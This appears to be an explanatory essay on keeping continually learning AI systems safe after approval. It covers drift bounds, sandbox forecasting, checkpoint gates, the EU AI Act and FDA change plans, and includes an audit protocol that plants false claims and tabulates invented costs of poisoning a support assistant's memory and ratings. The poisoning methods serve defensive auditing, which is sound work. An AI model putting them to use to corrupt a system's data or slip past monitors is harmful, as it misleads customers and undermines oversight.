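These cases are hypothetical, but training does cause unintended changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. A test suite written before that training would have been very unlikely to check for this change.

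The Oxford argument is about changes to weights and treats stored memory as less worrying, because people can delete a document. But memory also makes testing harder. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers can invent a large memory store but will struggle to imitate one built up over months, in which earlier events led to later ones. Its main concern is updates that people can't read and that can take a system arbitrarily far from the tested version.

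Some laws also rely on measurements made before release. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply certain rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The computing power used in training is a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones in use.

### Ways to keep an approval valid

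The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four remedies and admits that none is fully developed.

**Drift bounds** require a deployed model to stay within a measured distance of the tested one, and to be evaluated again if it moves further. *HERD* (2026) describes a learning system with such a limit, set at 0.05 on its own scale. When the researchers removed the parts that hold the weights in place, the model learned new tasks as well as before, but kept its old skills no better than a system without such protection. This suggests the protection did not reduce adaptability in that test, though the researchers ran the comparison only once.

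Choosing what to measure is difficult because a product launch can harmlessly change many answers, while a false refund period may change only one. The support company could require approval for every change to answers about refunds and safety, but allow many unapproved changes to answers about products.

Update logs record what the model learned after release. An auditor who returns after three months can use them with the lineage records described earlier to see which subjects have changed and concentrate on those.

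**Separating stable from changeable parts** would put safety behaviour in components that don't learn. In today's models, the same weights produce both the safety behaviour and the behaviour that is meant to change, so nobody can simply lock the weights responsible for safety. The support company could get some of the benefit by letting ordinary software decide who receives a refund. The assistant could still wrongly promise a refund, but it couldn't issue one.

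**Continuous certification** replaces a single approval with continuing oversight, in which regulators can see how the model behaves at any time. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) already proposed combining monitoring, retraining and repeated certification for military systems. Continuous certification requires much more access than a one-off audit, and Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each user's own version of a model could invade people's privacy.

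The Oxford post also expresses hope that researchers will learn to check the mechanisms inside a model directly. If they knew, for example, that 50 specific internal features produced refusals, they could check those after every update instead of asking the model thousands of questions. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers have no mature way to follow such features through training.

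### Testing where learning could lead

An auditor can also test how the system changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose doing this in a sandbox, a closed environment where copies of the system learn from controlled experience. For the support assistant, it could work like this:

1. Start several copies from the same checkpoint and memory store.
2. Give each copy a different three months of conversations. Testers could script some and have simulated customers, who react to the assistant's answers, produce the rest.
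3. Supply ratings and let each copy learn as it normally would.
4. Every simulated week, pause learning and test what the copy can do and how it tends to behave.
5. Use the results to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts how a system in a given state will change after given conversations.

The sandbox would show what the assistant could become and how much effort an attacker would need to change it that way. The monitor would watch the live assistant and warn staff before its behaviour became unacceptable. It should also report how uncertain each forecast is. This is mostly a plan so far. The one working monitor that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite predicts how a language model's behaviour changes within a single conversation.

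They concede two obstacles. One is that small differences may grow, as they do in weather forecasting. If the gap between two nearly identical copies doubled every night, a difference of 0.1% would exceed 100% after ten nights. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten nights.

The other obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several stable patterns. If the assistant once tells customers that kettles leak because people overfill them, customers may repeat this, and the assistant may save their remarks as confirmation. A sandboxed copy that doesn't make the first mistake won't enter this pattern, so testing may not reveal it. If 1% of possible histories ended badly, 300 randomly chosen runs would still all end well about 5% of the time. Attackers will also deliberately look for the histories that end badly.

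A single bad run proves that a problem exists, but testing can't rule one out, however many runs go well. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in real systems, and that developers can choose designs that avoid them. One option is an update rule that shrinks differences, as the running average does when two copies receive the same reports. Developers can also pause learning before the system goes beyond the period that the monitor can forecast. A predictable system can still lack integrity, though, since a running average will predictably follow persistent false reports.

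### When testing each checkpoint is enough

A simpler answer to the Oxford argument is for a company to train in private and release only checkpoints that have passed a gate. Customers then always use a fixed model, which testers can treat like any other. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this answer for systems that learn a set of well-defined tasks, but reject it for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user, because there would be too many versions and tasks to test.

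The answer holds under these conditions:

- The test includes everything that affects the answers, including the memory store.
- Nothing changes between one test and the next.
- There are few enough versions to test them all.
- Each test finishes before its version goes live.
- The tests cover the harms that matter, and the system doesn't train on them.

The support assistant's weights can meet these conditions because all customers share one checkpoint a night, but its memory store does not, since a new note can take effect within minutes. The company could hold new notes until the morning's test, but then even a warning about a leaking kettle would wait overnight. If the company gave each of 10,000 customers a separate model and each test took an hour, it would need 10,000 hours of testing every night.

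Faster update schedules leave little time for testing. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, a June 2026 position paper, praises Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, for updating every 1.5 to 2 hours, or 12 to 16 times a day. The paper argues that developers who receive continuous feedback give up performance by freezing their systems. It also calls for continual validation, but an outside auditor could hardly examine 12 versions a day.

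Gates that release only finished checkpoints keep customers from using a model that has temporarily forgotten earlier tasks. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) found that this can happen while a model is learning a new task, and that tests made only after each task don't detect it. Customers can still encounter the problem if the company updates the live model directly.

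An outside auditor can't keep up with nightly releases, so it makes more sense to audit the gate. The auditor could submit checkpoints with known faults to see whether the gate blocks them, and later test a few live checkpoints without warning. The audit should also cover the whole series of updates. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, scores each update against the originally deployed version, counts the individual cases that got worse and reports the worst stage. It also repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effect of update order from chance.

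### Measuring both adaptability and integrity

A gate that rejects every update will never admit a harmful one. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) makes this point about robots and other agents that learn from corrections, and argues that auditors should also count the useful updates a gate rejects. The auditor therefore has to test rejected updates too, and keep the results from the system so that it can't learn from them.

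A test of adaptability also has to separate what the system learned from what it could already do. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures initial ability and improvement separately, then checks whether the improvement lasts when the environment changes.

The following protocol measures adaptability and integrity on the same system.

1. **Copy the system.** Include the weights, memory store, checks and alarms, and cut the copy off from customers and live data.
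2. **Replay a genuine change.** Choose a past event with a known date that nobody used to tune the settings. Feed in the conversations and ratings from that period in their original order, and record how long the copy takes to answer 90% of test questions about the event correctly.
3. **Inject harmless marked data.** Invent a false claim that could hurt nobody, such as the capacity of a teapot that doesn't exist. Send it through each write path in turn, raising the budget until the copy repeats it in half its answers. The auditor keeps a private list of the injected items. The data itself should carry no visible mark, because a filter could simply search for it.
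4. **Time the detection.** Send the copy's alarms to the staff who normally handle them, without telling them when the test starts.
5. **Time the repair.** Stop the clock when the copy no longer repeats the claim and still answers correctly about the genuine change. A repair that wipes out everything the copy has learned doesn't count.
6. **Repeat.** Use other random seeds, other genuine changes and other false claims.

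The auditor should run the test questions on the copy every day. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) tested whether robots still followed reworded instructions. One method, PackNet, had the smallest loss from rewording at the end of training, at 1.16, but its average loss over the whole sequence was 6.41. For some other methods, the average was better than the final result, so neither figure is enough alone.

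Suppose the company tests two settings of the support assistant. The "fast" setting saves notes at once and accepts anyone with an email address. The "guarded" setting holds each note until enough separate customers agree or an employee approves it. It also requires a purchase and caps ratings at three a day per account. The genuine change is a fault in an old toaster that customers noticed before the company did. The auditor may spend $100 on accounts, at the prices assumed earlier, to plant the claim about the teapot, and submits it through conversations.

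All the results below are invented. Each # stands for 10% of that day's test questions answered wrongly.

```
          GENUINE CHANGE              PLANTED CLAIM
Day    Fast        Guarded         Fast        Guarded
 1     ######      ##########      ######
 2     ###         ##########      #########
 3     #           ##########      ##########
 4                 ########        ##########  ##
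 5                 ######          ##########  ###
 6                 ####            ##########
 7                 #               ##########
 8                 #               ##########
 9                                 #####
10
```

The fast setting reaches 90% correct answers on day 3 and the guarded one on day 7. Adding up each column gives the equivalent number of days of completely wrong answers. For a genuine change, the total is 1 day with the fast setting and 5 days with the guarded one. For the planted claim, it is 8 days with the fast setting and half a day with the guarded one.

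If these errors are equally harmful, the guarded setting is better when there are more than about 0.53 attacks for every genuine change, because it saves 7.5 days per attack and loses 4 days per genuine change. The company can estimate the number of genuine changes from its own history. The number of attacks is harder to predict, partly because a system that is easy to attack will probably attract more of them.

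The next table, whose figures are also invented, gives the other measurements. Each cost is the lowest budget that made half the answers false. The detection and repair times come from runs with a $100 budget or with the stolen passwords shown.

| Write path and setting | Cost of changing half the answers | Time to detection | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation saved as a note, fast | $0.05 | 8 days | 1 day |
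| Conversation saved as a note, guarded | $240 | 5 days | 1 day |
| Ratings, fast | $0.05 | 12 days | 2 days |
| Ratings, guarded | $680 | Not detected, as no answers changed | None needed |
| Help page, fast | One stolen password | 3 days | 4 hours |
| Help page, guarded | Two stolen passwords | 1 day | 4 hours |

These results wouldn't show which safeguard was responsible, because the settings differ in several ways. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two versions of an agent that differ only in how much performance on earlier tasks they may lose when they accept an update. The support company could add one safeguard at a time and drop any that slows learning without making an attack harder.

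The protocol has other weaknesses. Recorded customers can't react to the copy's new answers, so the replay leaves out the feedback between the assistant and its customers. There are no genuine notes about a nonexistent teapot to compete with a false one, so the auditor should also plant a false claim about a familiar product. The table lists the costs of the cheapest attacks the auditor found, but real attackers may think of cheaper ones.

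### What the EU's AI Act permits

The AI Act's specific rules for systems that continue to learn apply only to high-risk systems. This category covers safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A shop's support assistant would probably fall outside it.

These duties don't apply yet. The amending law that postponed them, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The classification rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

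The text of Article 15 published by the Future of Life Institute allows a high-risk system to keep learning, but requires its developer to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The false explanation for leaking kettles would be such a feedback loop. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It sets no maximum learning speed and no minimum cost of attack. Its security duties refer to "unauthorised third parties", and it isn't obvious whether this includes a customer who is entitled to submit ratings but submits false ones.

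Some products may be exempt from some of these duties. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where other EU product law gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

**Article 43** requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Changes through continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the original assessment must also have covered them. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Omnibus has amended the article and the text shown there is out of date, so providers should check the current wording.

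A provider could therefore get one approval for thousands of later versions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, stresses that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But the provider chooses how broadly to define that assessment and, for most of the listed purposes, carries it out without an outside body. An overly generous drift limit might go unchallenged until a regulator investigated.

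Approving systems separately can also miss problems in how they interact. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. A planned update, which needs no new assessment, improves the risk estimates for elderly patients. The alarm system then receives scores unlike those its developers tested it on, and may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

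Providers must also monitor their systems after release, partly to catch risks from continued learning (Recital 155, Future of Life Institute copy). In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how Article 43 fits with the existing medical device rules.

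### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain:

- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
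- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Other changes can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens says the guidance doesn't itself create legally enforceable duties.

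The plan makes the manufacturer commit to its tests before seeing the results, so it can't easily relax a test that a new version has failed. But the FDA reviews the plan, not each later version. If the plan relies on a trusted test set and someone corrupts it, a harmful update could follow the approved procedure exactly. To rule this out, a reviewer would have to ask who can edit the test data and what happened the last time someone tried to poison it.
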